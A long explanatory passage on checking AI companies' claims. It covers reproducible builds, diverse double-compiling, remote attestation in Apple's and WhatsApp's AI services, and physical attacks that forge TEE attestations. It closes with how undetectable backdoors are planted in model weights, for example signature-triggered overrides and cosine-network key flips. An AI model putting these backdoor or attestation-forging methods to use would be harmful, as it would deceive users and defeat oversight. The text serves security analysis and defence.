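A user who relies on a single rebuilder has only moved their trust from the company to the rebuilder. With several rebuilders, an attacker has to corrupt more than one. Suppose there are three, each with a 0.05 probability of being under an attacker's control, and the user installs a program only if all three report a match. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them are compromised is

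0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. The user pays for this in convenience, since one rebuilder with a broken server can hold up every update. If the user accepts any two matching reports out of three, the probability that at least two are compromised is 0.00725, or about 1 in 138. That is still much better than 1 in 20. Debian already packages a tool, repro-threshold, that brings this kind of threshold to its installer.

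The multiplication is only valid if the rebuilders fail independently. Suppose that all three use the same compiler, and that there is a 0.02 probability that someone has rigged it as Thompson did. A rigged compiler fools all of them at once, so the probability that all three wrongly report a match becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201.

This probability is about 160 times higher than before. Adding more rebuilders barely helps, because even a hundred would leave it at 0.02.

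Rebuilders have to use the same compiler as the original build, because different compilers produce different binaries and the hashes would never match. Debian's rebuilders therefore install the versions of the tools that Debian used. If that compiler is corrupt, it can corrupt the rebuilt binary in the same way, and the hashes will still match. Reproducible builds are therefore good evidence against a corrupt build server or a dishonest release engineer, but poor evidence against a corrupt compiler.

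### Compiling the compiler twice

Diverse double-compiling is a practical defence against Thompson's attack that uses a second compiler to check the first. Until the 2000s, many security experts believed that no such defence existed. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a few sentences, and David A. Wheeler developed it in a 2005 paper and then in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

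The tester has the source code of the suspect compiler, A, and working binaries of both A and the second compiler, T. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006) describes the procedure as four compilations of A's source code.

| Step | What the tester compiles | Compiler used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source of A | A | X |
| 2 | Source of A | T | Y |
| 3 | Source of A | X | V |
| 4 | Source of A | Y | W |

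The tester then compares V with W, bit by bit. Different compilers produced X and Y, so the two will normally look quite different. But both are translations of the same source, so they should behave in the same way. When X and Y each compile the source of A, the outputs V and W should therefore match exactly.

If A is rigged, it detects its own source in step 1 and inserts the backdoor into X, which then inserts it into V. T does not contain the backdoor, so Y and W are clean, and the difference between V and W reveals the attack. If the developers of A used A itself to build the binary they distribute, as is usually the case, that binary should also be identical to W. This comparison links the distributed binary to the source.

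The conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Wheeler discusses on his web page, *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

- T can compile the source of A.
- A is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. T need not be.
- T does not contain a backdoor that affects this test. T can be malicious in some other way.
- The computer, the operating system and the program that compares the files do not interfere with the test.

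The third assumption matters most, because critics object that the method only replaces one compiler that people have to trust with another. But to beat the test, an attacker has to rig both compilers in compatible ways, and the tester can choose T after the attack has taken place. T might be an old compiler for a different kind of processor, or a slow, simple one that the tester wrote for the test. Wheeler also formally proved that the method works if its assumptions hold, and tried it on four compilers, including the very large and widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted.

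A poor choice of T weakens the evidence. When developers used the method on the compiler in GNU Mes, a project described below, they compiled it on three different Linux systems and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this but noted that the test raised confidence only somewhat, because all three systems had used versions of GCC and shared many other components. The developers later added a different compiler, tcc, and the result still matched.

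### Growing a compiler from a seed

A third defence is to stop relying on inherited compilers. Nearly every compiler binary came from an earlier compiler, in a chain that goes back decades and that nobody can now inspect. Bootstrappable builds start a new chain from a program so small that a person can check every byte.

*Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) describes such a seed, which only converts hexadecimal numbers written as text into the corresponding bytes. For example, it turns `48 65 6C 6C 6F` into five bytes that a computer displays as "Hello". With the right numbers, the output is a working program. Because the seed does so little, someone with the processor's manual can check by hand that it does nothing else.

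The builder then writes a slightly more capable program as a list of numbers with comments, and feeds it to the seed. This second program might let people refer to places in memory by name instead of counting bytes. The builder uses it to make an assembler, which translates short instruction names into machine code, then uses the assembler to make a compiler for a small part of C. That compiler builds a more complete one, and the process continues up to GCC. People can read the source for every stage, and no stage needs a binary from outside the chain.

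Developers build GNU Guix, a complete operating system, through a chain of this kind that includes GNU Mes. In 2023 they reduced the seed for its compilers to 357 bytes. The build still needs a running Linux kernel and an existing program to direct the steps, so more than 357 bytes must be trusted, but far less than before. The developers of Go use a less demanding method. Anyone can start from version 1.4, which is written in C, use it to build 1.5, use that to build 1.6, and continue to the current version. No version has to compile itself, so a backdoor like Thompson's can't stay hidden within the chain, although the C compiler used to build version 1.4 still needs checking.

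Bootstrapping everything would be excessive for most companies. They can let specialists do it once and then compare the resulting compiler with the one they use.

### The release that differed from the repository

All these methods start from the published source, but a program may have more than one. Open-source developers usually keep their code in a public repository, where people can see each change. For each release, many also upload a separate archive of source files, and Linux distributions often build from that archive.

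In 2024 an attacker using the name Jia Tan exploited this gap in xz, a compression tool that nearly every Linux system includes. The attacker had spent more than two years making useful contributions and had become one of the project's maintainers. In February and March, Jia Tan published two releases with a backdoor. Most of the hidden code was in the public repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the decompressor. Only the release archives contained the script that unpacked this code during a build and inserted it into the xz library. On some systems the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on those machines.

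Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor in late March 2024 because remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. The backdoored releases had reached development versions of several distributions but few of the stable versions that most people use.

Reproducible builds would probably not have caught this attack. Anyone rebuilding from the release archive would have run the same script, produced the same backdoored library and reported a match. A build from the repository, which lacked the activating script, would have been clean, and comparing the two builds would have revealed a problem. So would comparing the archive directly with the repository, if someone had examined the build script closely. Few people did this, partly because release archives often contain automatically generated files that are not in the repository.

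Researchers have begun to automate the comparison. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool that matches the contents of a released package to a particular point in its repository's history. Its developers tested it on 2,984 popular Python packages. The usual method of matching by version label appeared to work for 85% of them. For the other 15%, auditors had more than 10.3 million recorded changes to search, which VCAligner reduced to under 65,000. The tool also separates files that exist only in the release from files whose contents have changed.

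The hypothetical company can fix this with little effort by building each release directly from a published, numbered version of its repository. Rebuilders should then fetch the source from that repository themselves.

### How much AI serving software can outsiders rebuild?

The harness is easy to check because it is ordinary code and the company can choose tools that give reproducible results. A hosted agent also needs software to run the model, and much of that is harder to check.

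Developers write a lot of AI software in Python and get their libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Unlike Debian, PyPI has no defined way to do reproducible builds, as Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*. Dietrich and White examined 12,180 popular PyPI releases. They excluded 1,731 that contained compiled components, which neither of their two rebuilding tools handles. Of the rest, one tool built 68.0% and the other 56.5%. Only 15.4% of the first tool's results and 19.1% of the second's were identical to the published files.

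These low figures mainly reflect poor record-keeping. Debian builds its packages on its own servers and records the tools it used, while PyPI accepts packages that authors have built in many different ways. One tool failed on 1,400 releases because it could not find the repository. Both tools failed on releases of LiteLLM, a library that many developers use to connect their software to AI models. One could not obtain a build tool that the release required, and the other did not support the build tool that LiteLLM uses.

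Dietrich and White also wrote a program, daleq4py, that applies fixed rules to decide whether two packages differ only in harmless ways. Where the source was equivalent, it accepted 60.2% of the first tool's rebuilds and 78.9% of the second's. A match under these rules is weaker evidence than a hash match, because users also have to trust the rules' definition of "harmless".

The compiled components they set aside do most of the computation in AI. On a typical server with Nvidia chips, the situation is roughly as follows.

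| Part of the system | Is the source public? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The company's harness and server program | Yes, if the company publishes them | A full rebuild, if the company records its tools |
| Python libraries | Mostly | An exact match for some, a looser match for many more |
| GPU code in open projects such as PyTorch and vLLM | Mostly | A rebuild with the same tools, which include closed Nvidia programs |
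| Nvidia's mathematical libraries and much of its driver | No | That the file is the one Nvidia released |
| Firmware in the GPU and other chips | Mostly no | That the manufacturer signed it |

PyTorch and vLLM, which are used to run models, are open source, but rebuilding them for Nvidia GPUs still depends on a closed Nvidia program to produce the final GPU instructions. Diverse double-compiling can't test that program because its first step is to compile the program's source, which Nvidia has not published. Some serving software also generates GPU code when it starts on the server, and may time several versions and keep the fastest. This code is not in the package that rebuilders compare, and it can vary between machines.

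Firmware is the low-level software that manufacturers load into their chips. Thompson warned that backdoors are harder to detect in lower-level software, and that one in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to find. An outsider can check that a chip's firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, but the manufacturer could sign firmware that contains a backdoor.

Closed libraries such as Nvidia's matter more for some claims than for others. A user who runs the harness on a laptop can check claim A without any of Nvidia's software. For claim C, that every request passes through the published filter, a rebuilder could confirm that the server program calls the filter when the setting is on. But if the filter is a learned model, closed libraries compute its scores, and a fault in those libraries could make the filter pass every request. Claim B, that the model refuses to help with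 biological weapons, has the same weakness. Researchers have also shown that compilers for neural networks can alter a model's behaviour.

A partial rebuild is still very useful. A cheating AI company would find it far easier to change its own server program than to get a backdoor into a chipmaker's library. If outsiders can rebuild everything except Nvidia's parts, and can confirm that those parts are the ones Nvidia gives to everybody, the company can't hide a change in the program it distributes without help from a supplier. Users still have to trust Nvidia, but a backdoor in a library that thousands of companies use is riskier for the attacker than one on a single company's server.

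### What a match proves

If the hashes match and the tools were trustworthy, the binary does what the source describes, whether that is good or bad. Levsen points out that insecure software remains insecure when someone builds it reproducibly. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 discovery that Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting code to people's programs. Diverse double-compiling would not typically detect this, because it tests whether a compiler matches its source, not whether the source is acceptable.

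The harness in the previous section let the agent run `find` without asking, although `find` can delete files. If the company publishes that source, builds from it honestly and invites three rebuilders to check, all three will get the same hash as the company. The binary they have confirmed will still let the agent delete files without asking.

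## Checking what a remote server is running

Three rebuilders may agree on the hash of the company's server program, but none of them can see what its servers have loaded. Asking a server for its hash doesn't help, because a program that skips the filter can send back the hash of the program that applies it. The evidence has to come from something the company's software can't control, which in practice means the chip.

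### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a small program called a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads everything else. In measured boot, each stage computes the hash of the next one before handing over control, and sends it to a protected register in the hardware. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only add to what is there, and the hardware then calculates

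new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two values end to end. If the register starts at zero, the company's server might go through these steps:

R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(firmware))
R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(kernel))
R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(server program))
R₄ = H(R₃ ‖ H(settings file))

The last value, R₄, is the machine's measurement. If an engineer changes "filter = on" to "filter = off" in the settings file, R₄ changes completely. If an attacker installs a doctored kernel, the bootloader records the kernel's hash before running it. The kernel can't then erase that record, because it would have to find an input that returns the register to the expected value, and nobody knows how to do that for a good hash function. Nothing measures the first stage, so manufacturers build it into the chip.

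*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the AMD processors that run WhatsApp's AI features. On these chips, a small separate processor measures the software that a virtual machine starts from, including its kernel and start-up options. Hashing a whole disk at every start would take too long, so such systems usually measure one hash that covers the disk, and the kernel checks each block against that hash when it reads the block.

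### Getting the measurement to a distant user

Remote attestation sends the measurement to someone without physical access to the machine. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. On servers, the TEE is often a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks access by the hypervisor, the data centre's software for running many virtual machines on one computer. Without this isolation, an administrator could change the program after it was measured.

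1. The user's software picks a fresh random value and sends it to the server.
2. The program in the TEE, which has created a pair of encryption keys, asks the chip for an attestation that covers both the random value and the public key.
3. The chip adds the measurement and signs everything with a secret key of its own.
4. The user's software checks the signature, following a chain of certificates up to the chip maker's public key.
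5. It checks that the random value is the one it sent, and that the measurement belongs to a published release.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the request so that only the program in that TEE can read it.

The random value stops the company from replaying an old attestation. The encryption key stops it from forwarding a genuine attestation from a server running the expected code while another server reads and answers the request.

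Users need the expected measurement for step 5. If the build is reproducible, they or a rebuilder can compute it from the source. Otherwise they have to rely on the company to provide it.

Most AI computation happens on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode in which it encrypts its traffic with the processor and signs its own attestation. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Nvidia has not publicly documented how this attestation works, and that checking it ultimately depends on Nvidia's cloud service.

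*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the machine was launched with the approved software. If an attacker later exploits a bug to change the program's behavior in memory, the measurement stays the same. Like a matching build, a matching measurement also does not reveal faults that were already in the source.

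### Whom the user still has to trust

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, explains that users have to believe AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, has no exploitable holes in its security firmware and issues genuine certificates. In return, they no longer need to trust the hypervisor or the cloud company's administrators. This is a good trade for most people, since AMD has less reason to lie about an AI company's filter than the AI company does. But anyone who stole AMD's root key, or a government that could compel AMD to use it, could certify a chip that doesn't exist.

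Users also have trouble withdrawing trust from a single chip. The certificates for individual AMD chips last seven years, and Bakos Lang and colleagues found that AMD has no way to revoke one. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, the software that checks attestations needs its own list of chips to reject.

Users almost always leave the six steps to an app, which usually comes from the company whose servers it is checking. A company that wanted to cheat could ship a version that skips the comparison. Outsiders can reverse-engineer the app to look for this, which is easier than breaking into a data centre but still a lot of work.

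The largest remaining assumption is that attackers don't have physical access to the server, and researchers showed in 2025 that this assumption was weak. The two best-documented AI services that rely on attestation treated this risk differently.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company wanted researchers to be able to verify its privacy promises and confirm that the software they inspected was the software running in production.

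Before Apple runs a new software version on its servers, it records the version's measurements in a public transparency log. The user's phone receives attestations from a group of servers and encrypts its request only to those whose measurements match a logged release, which excludes any server running unlisted software. If Apple listed a malicious version, the entry would remain in the log as evidence.

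Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build, including the operating system and applications, within 90 days of the log entry. Until an image is published, phones may rely on software that no outsider has inspected.

Much of the design limits what Apple's own staff can do. The servers have no remote login or general logging, and they can export only the kinds of metrics that Apple has approved in advance. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, fits each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers reach the data centre. An independent relay hides each user's internet address, which makes it hard for someone who has compromised one server to steer a particular person's requests to it.

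Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the research environment, which lets anyone with a suitable Mac download a release, check the log's consistency, start and modify the software in a virtual machine, and run demonstration models. Apple offers up to $1 million for an attack that lets an outsider run arbitrary code on the servers, and $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

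Apple has released much less source code. It published the components that create and check attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log, the filter on outgoing logs and the research tools, all under a limited-use licence. Researchers have to study most of the rest as binaries. Nobody could connect the source X published to its servers. Outsiders can tell exactly which binary Apple's servers run, but they mostly can't rebuild it from source or read it easily.

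The security firm Trail of Bits called the design exceptional at launch, but its *PCC* pointed out that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. Apple made the chips, wrote the software and certified the servers, so the system gave much better assurance against tampering by a rogue Apple engineer than by Apple itself. The firm also thought that Apple's custom AI hardware would be hard to examine and might have flaws that other makers had already fixed. Apple's GPUs, unlike Nvidia's, were vulnerable to LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read another's chatbot output. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted that it was unclear which machine learning code Apple would release for audit.

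Researchers have since found at least one serious vulnerability. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server at startup. Someone who controlled the server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect records of the server's AI activity to their own machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. The discovery is a good argument for publication, because the researcher used Apple's research environment to find the flaw, and part of the cause was visible in the published source, where a function meant to validate part of the configuration contained no code.

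The biggest change since launch came in June 2026, when Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these servers use Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps a public, append-only ledger of the hardware. Attestation for components that could leak user data if compromised has to rest on at least two independent makers. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Google Cloud said the host machines' software, which it developed with Apple, is open source.

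This partly answers the objection about Apple's keys, because Apple alone can no longer vouch for those servers, but Apple also no longer controls the buildings that house them. InfoQ (2026) quoted a commenter who feared that Apple's AI could become a "privacy-polished frontend" for Google's Gemini if Apple handled the boundary badly. Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, required more trust at first, because Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design for the initial release and promised further attestation later.

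### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, which makes it difficult to offer AI summaries. Meta's solution, Private Processing, decrypts the messages only inside TEEs. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that nobody, including Meta, would have access to them there. The phone checks the attestation of a server called the orchestrator, and Cloudflare, an outside company, signs the log entries for approved software.

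Meta hired Trail of Bits to test the system before launch. Six consultants worked on it in February 2025 with full access to the source code and test machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits published the main lessons in April 2026 in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Four of the high-severity issues could each have led a phone to trust a server that it should have rejected.

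One problem was that the TEE loaded a settings file after the chip had taken the measurement, so the measurement didn't cover the file. An insider at Meta could have used it to add code, for example to copy every message, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and restricts what they can contain.

A similar gap involved the tables that the host gives a virtual machine at startup to describe the available devices. The measurement left these out, so a malicious host could have described fake devices and gained access to memory that the TEE was supposed to protect. Meta wrote a new bootloader that compares the tables with a hash included in the measurement.

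The phone also relied on the firmware's own report of its patch level. AMD regularly fixes holes in its security firmware, so phones should reject chips that run old versions. But compromised old firmware could report a newer version number. AMD's chips derive their signing key partly from the firmware version, and AMD's certificate for that key lists the version. Meta now checks the certificate.

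Finally, nothing guaranteed that an attestation was fresh, because Meta had left out the random value in step 1. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to run a fake server anywhere. Each attestation now includes a random value from the user's connection.

These faults were in what the chip measured and what the phone checked, so somebody who read only the code that summarises messages would have found none of them.

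Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. Two of the partly fixed issues were of high severity. Outsiders still can't rebuild the server images from public source. They also can't confirm that every chip is intact and in Meta's custody, although Meta now logs a hash of each chip's certificate so they can look for chips publicly known to be compromised. The eight unfixed issues were all of low severity or informational. One was the reliance on Cloudflare to vouch honestly for the log. Meta replied that an attack would need two companies to cooperate, and that future versions would replace this trust with cryptographic checks. Meta also left the sizes of the AI's answers visible, judging that an attacker would learn very little from them.

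Bakos Lang and colleagues, of the security firm NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on a separate review and reported 21 findings. One was that an attacker could have kept using outdated server images indefinitely, including ones with known vulnerabilities, because the phone didn't check how old the log's approval was. Approvals for server images now expire after three weeks. The reviewers concluded that users still have to trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour in the closed parts, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly, which relays the traffic.

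### Attacks with a hand on the machine

In 2025 researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which an attacker attaches a small device to a server's memory. WireTap and Battering RAM work only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with DDR5, as SecurityWeek explained, so it affects the latest servers.

Earlier work put the price of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for less than $1,000 from parts hobbyists can buy second-hand. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which the server's operator already does. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes three minutes for the attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes.

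| What the researchers attacked | What they achieved |
|---|---|
| Intel's TEEs, SGX and TDX | They extracted a signing key from a fully up-to-date machine and could then forge attestations for any software |
| AMD's newest SEV-SNP chips | They extracted secret keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine |
| Nvidia's confidential GPUs | They passed off another computer's GPU attestation as their own and ran AI work with no protection at all |

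A company that did this could run its agent without the filter and send every user a valid signature on the measurement of a server with the filter on.

The makers have declined to treat this as a flaw in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates. A software update wouldn't be enough anyway. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to how current chips encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's older consumer chips had stronger memory encryption, but Intel gave it up in server chips when the amount of protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

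Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected that secure enclaves are supposed to resist attackers with physical access. *TEE Anchor* correctly observes that guarded data centres make physical attacks harder. But a data centre guarded by the company defends the user against a burglar or a lone engineer, not against the company itself.

Attestation is stronger evidence when the company rents its servers from a large cloud provider, because the company's staff can't reach the servers' memory without the provider's help. Even then, users need to know that the chip is in the provider's building, because a key taken from a second-hand server produces an equally valid signature. Google now offers a public registry where anyone can look up an Intel chip's identifier to see whether the chip belongs to Google, as *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud ‘provenance checks’* describes.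 Apple's hardware ledger and Meta's log of certificates have a similar purpose.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan chips using only software, without physical access. Because these chips derive their signing keys from that secret and the firmware version, whoever has the secret can produce the key for any version, including the latest. On those chips, even the certificate check that Meta added would accept an attacker's claim to be running up-to-date firmware.

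### Very large models

WhatsApp's summaries come from a version of Meta's Llama model with eight billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes and fit easily in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100 GPU. A model with two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 of these GPUs just to hold them, and the GPUs would have to exchange data constantly. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered WhatsApp's single-GPU design safe from eavesdropping on the links between GPUs, but warned that a version using several GPUs might be vulnerable to someone with physical access, because those links were unencrypted.

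*AViD Workshop 2026* concluded in May that confidential computing was not yet practical for running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes. Apple announced its Google expansion a month later, and now uses confidential computing to run its most demanding AI features on models it built with technology from Google's Gemini. The announcement doesn't give the models' size, so it is hard to tell how close Apple has come to running the most powerful models this way. Because filter models are small, a company could attest its filter and server program long before it could attest a frontier model.

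### Is the filter on?

Claim C is that every request passes through the published safety filter. PCC and Private Processing are designed to protect users' privacy, so they do not try to prove anything like this. The same technique can be used for Claim C if the company measures everything that could turn the filter off or make it useless.

| What the company has to measure | What it could do otherwise |
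|---|---|
| The server program | Skip the call to the filter, or let requests through when the filter crashes |
| The filter's weights | Substitute a model that approves everything |
| The filter's instructions | Tell it to ignore a whole category of harm |
| The on/off setting and the threshold | Block scores above 1.1 when the highest possible score is 1 |
| The rules for later changes | Switch the filter off remotely after the measurement |

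Engineers are most likely to miss the last row. Many companies keep switches like this on a separate configuration service so they can change them without restarting anything. A server that reads its filter setting from such a service has the same weakness as Meta's settings file, and its attestation will pass whether the filter is on or off. To prevent this, the company would have to build the setting into the measured software, and each change to it would then require a new release and a new log entry.

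Among large public services, WhatsApp seems to come closest to having an attested filter. A model called the Output Guard checks whether each summary meets Meta's standards. It runs in its own TEE, and the orchestrator verifies its attestation before sending it anything. The user's phone checks the orchestrator, so it has indirect evidence about the filter. Bakos Lang and colleagues report that Cloudflare's log also contains hashes of the models' prompts.

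But the Output Guard is a private model. Meta shows private weights only to outside reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements, so the public can learn at most that the filter hasn't changed, not what it blocks. Hess and colleagues also found that the check on private files such as weights could fail without anyone noticing. Meta has fixed this, so the server now won't start if the check fails.

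*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype aimed at claims like C. A developer puts an open-source filter inside a wrapper program and runs it in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The developer loads the private agent only after the chip has measured the wrapper, and the agent's traffic has to go through the wrapper. Each answer comes with an attestation that covers the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the answer. Anyone with the open-source code can check that the filter handled the answer, without seeing the agent's prompts.

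The researchers simulated cheating by changing a line of the filter, a byte of the attestation or the answer, and the check detected every attempt. Answers took 34% longer on average. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small machine that would have been enough without the TEE, mainly because the TEE has to hold the whole system in memory. The price difference would presumably be smaller for a company that already uses large servers.

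Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. In their test, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material. A dishonest developer can study the open-source filter and design an agent whose bad answers get past it. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE may be able to bypass the filter entirely. The filter also ran on an outside company's servers, so the attestation showed that the wrapper had sent the text to the named service, but not which weights had scored it. Running the filter's model on a confidential GPU and including a hash of its weights in the measurement could avoid that problem.

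Claim C is also harder for users to check than a privacy claim, because a safety filter is there largely to stop other people. A phone that connects only to attested servers protects its owner's privacy. A careful user can likewise confirm that their own requests go through the filter, but someone who wants help with a weapon would prefer a server without one and has no reason to check. The company could run attested servers for the public and unfiltered ones for a favoured customer, and every check by an ordinary user would pass.

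To rule this out, the company could encrypt the model's weights and have an independent party release the key only to servers whose attestation shows that the filter is on. As long as no other copy of the weights existed, any machine that could run the model would then have to run the filter too. But the company in this example has published its weights, so anyone can run the model without the filter. Attestation can therefore support claim C for each connection to the company's own service, but not for the model wherever it runs.

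## Judging a model from its published weights

Claim B, that the model refuses to help anyone make biological weapons, depends on the weights. The company has published them, and their hash identifies which model the claim is about but doesn't show how that model behaves. With an ordinary program, the next step would be to read the source code, but a model has no exact equivalent.

### What plays the part of source code

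Weights are more like a binary than like source code, because an automatic process produces them and a computer can run them. They are harder to read than a binary, which consists of instructions that an engineer can turn back into readable code. A single weight, such as 0.0173, only multiplies one number in one layer. A forum post, *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, compares this with Thompson's backdoor, which a skilled reverse engineer could still have found in the compiler's machine code. Nobody can yet reverse-engineer a large neural network completely.

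The training data, training code and settings are closer to source code than the weights are, because they are in a form people can read and together determine what the model learns. But a reviewer can't work out from them what the model will do, the way they can read `delete_file` and see when the agent asks before deleting a file. There is also far too much data to read in full. A model with 13 billion weights, small by current standards, may learn from 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

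Outsiders can't easily repeat the training and compare hashes either, because two runs of the same code on the same data rarely give identical weights. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. Each training step builds on the last, so tiny differences spread through all the weights.

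Engineers can force the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that this adds 1.6–8.2% overhead when training a model with seven billion weights on eight GPUs. Fixing the order is much harder when a single layer is spread over several GPUs, where the existing deterministic settings lose 64–89% of the bandwidth between chips. A volunteer can rebuild a Debian package on a home computer, but even with perfect determinism, rebuilding a model would mean paying for the whole training run again. Published estimates of that cost are $60–120 million for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest of 2024.

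### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, a dishonest trainer might hide a backdoor in them, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some models, a trainer can hide a backdoor that no feasible inspection will reveal.

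"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits of any application so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle could then sell this service to people who want loans.

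"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. Whether a backdoor meets this definition depends on the inspector's access. An inspector with query access can only send inputs and look at the outputs, while one with full access also has the architecture and every weight.

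The construction for query access uses digital signatures.

1. Snoogle takes a finished classifier and treats each input as two parts, a message and some digits that hardly matter, such as the pennies in the loan amount.
2. It adds a small component that checks whether those digits form a valid signature of the message.
3. If they don't, which is practically always, the classifier's normal answer goes through. If they do, the component overrides it.
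4. To use the backdoor, Snoogle signs the message with its secret key and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

Finding an input that triggers this backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so the bank will not find one by testing, however many inputs it tries. Having the weights doesn't make the search easier, and neither does seeing triggers that Snoogle made for other people. But an inspector with full access might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it, though they thought a trainer could in some cases. They also showed that some signature checks take up about four neural network layers, which would fit easily in a large model.

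The constructions for full access are more surprising, because Snoogle can use the agreed algorithm and the agreed data, and tamper only with the random numbers. One of them applies to a simple kind of network that computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here x is the list of numbers that describes an applicant, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies each of those numbers by a random one and adds up the results. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while the gᵢ and bᵢ keep their random starting values. Snoogle picks a secret key k and chooses the gᵢ so that every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to any input flips the sign of every cosine, so the sum also changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval.

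To an inspector who has all the weights, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart from honestly generated ones is as hard as certain lattice problems on which much of the newer cryptography depends. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor lets anyone who sees an application before and after Snoogle has altered it get the key by subtracting one from the other.

| Construction | Models it covers | What the inspector can have | What has to be hard |
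|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | Forging a signature |
| Cosine network | One hidden layer with random features | Everything | Lattice problems |
| ReLU network (a common simple type) | One hidden layer with random features | Everything | Finding a faint planted pattern in random data |

Large language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the full-access theorems don't cover them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights could survive ordinary training. They also left open whether a naturally trained model could contain a backdoor that is both undetectable to someone with full access and impossible to copy from examples.

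The signature method carries over more readily, since it only needs a trainer willing to write a component into the weights by hand. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor for language models by writing it directly into the weights. So the hypothetical company could cheat by publishing weights containing a trigger that outsiders would never find by testing. It is still unknown whether the company could also hide the mechanism from someone who examines the weights.

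### Backdoors that researchers have planted

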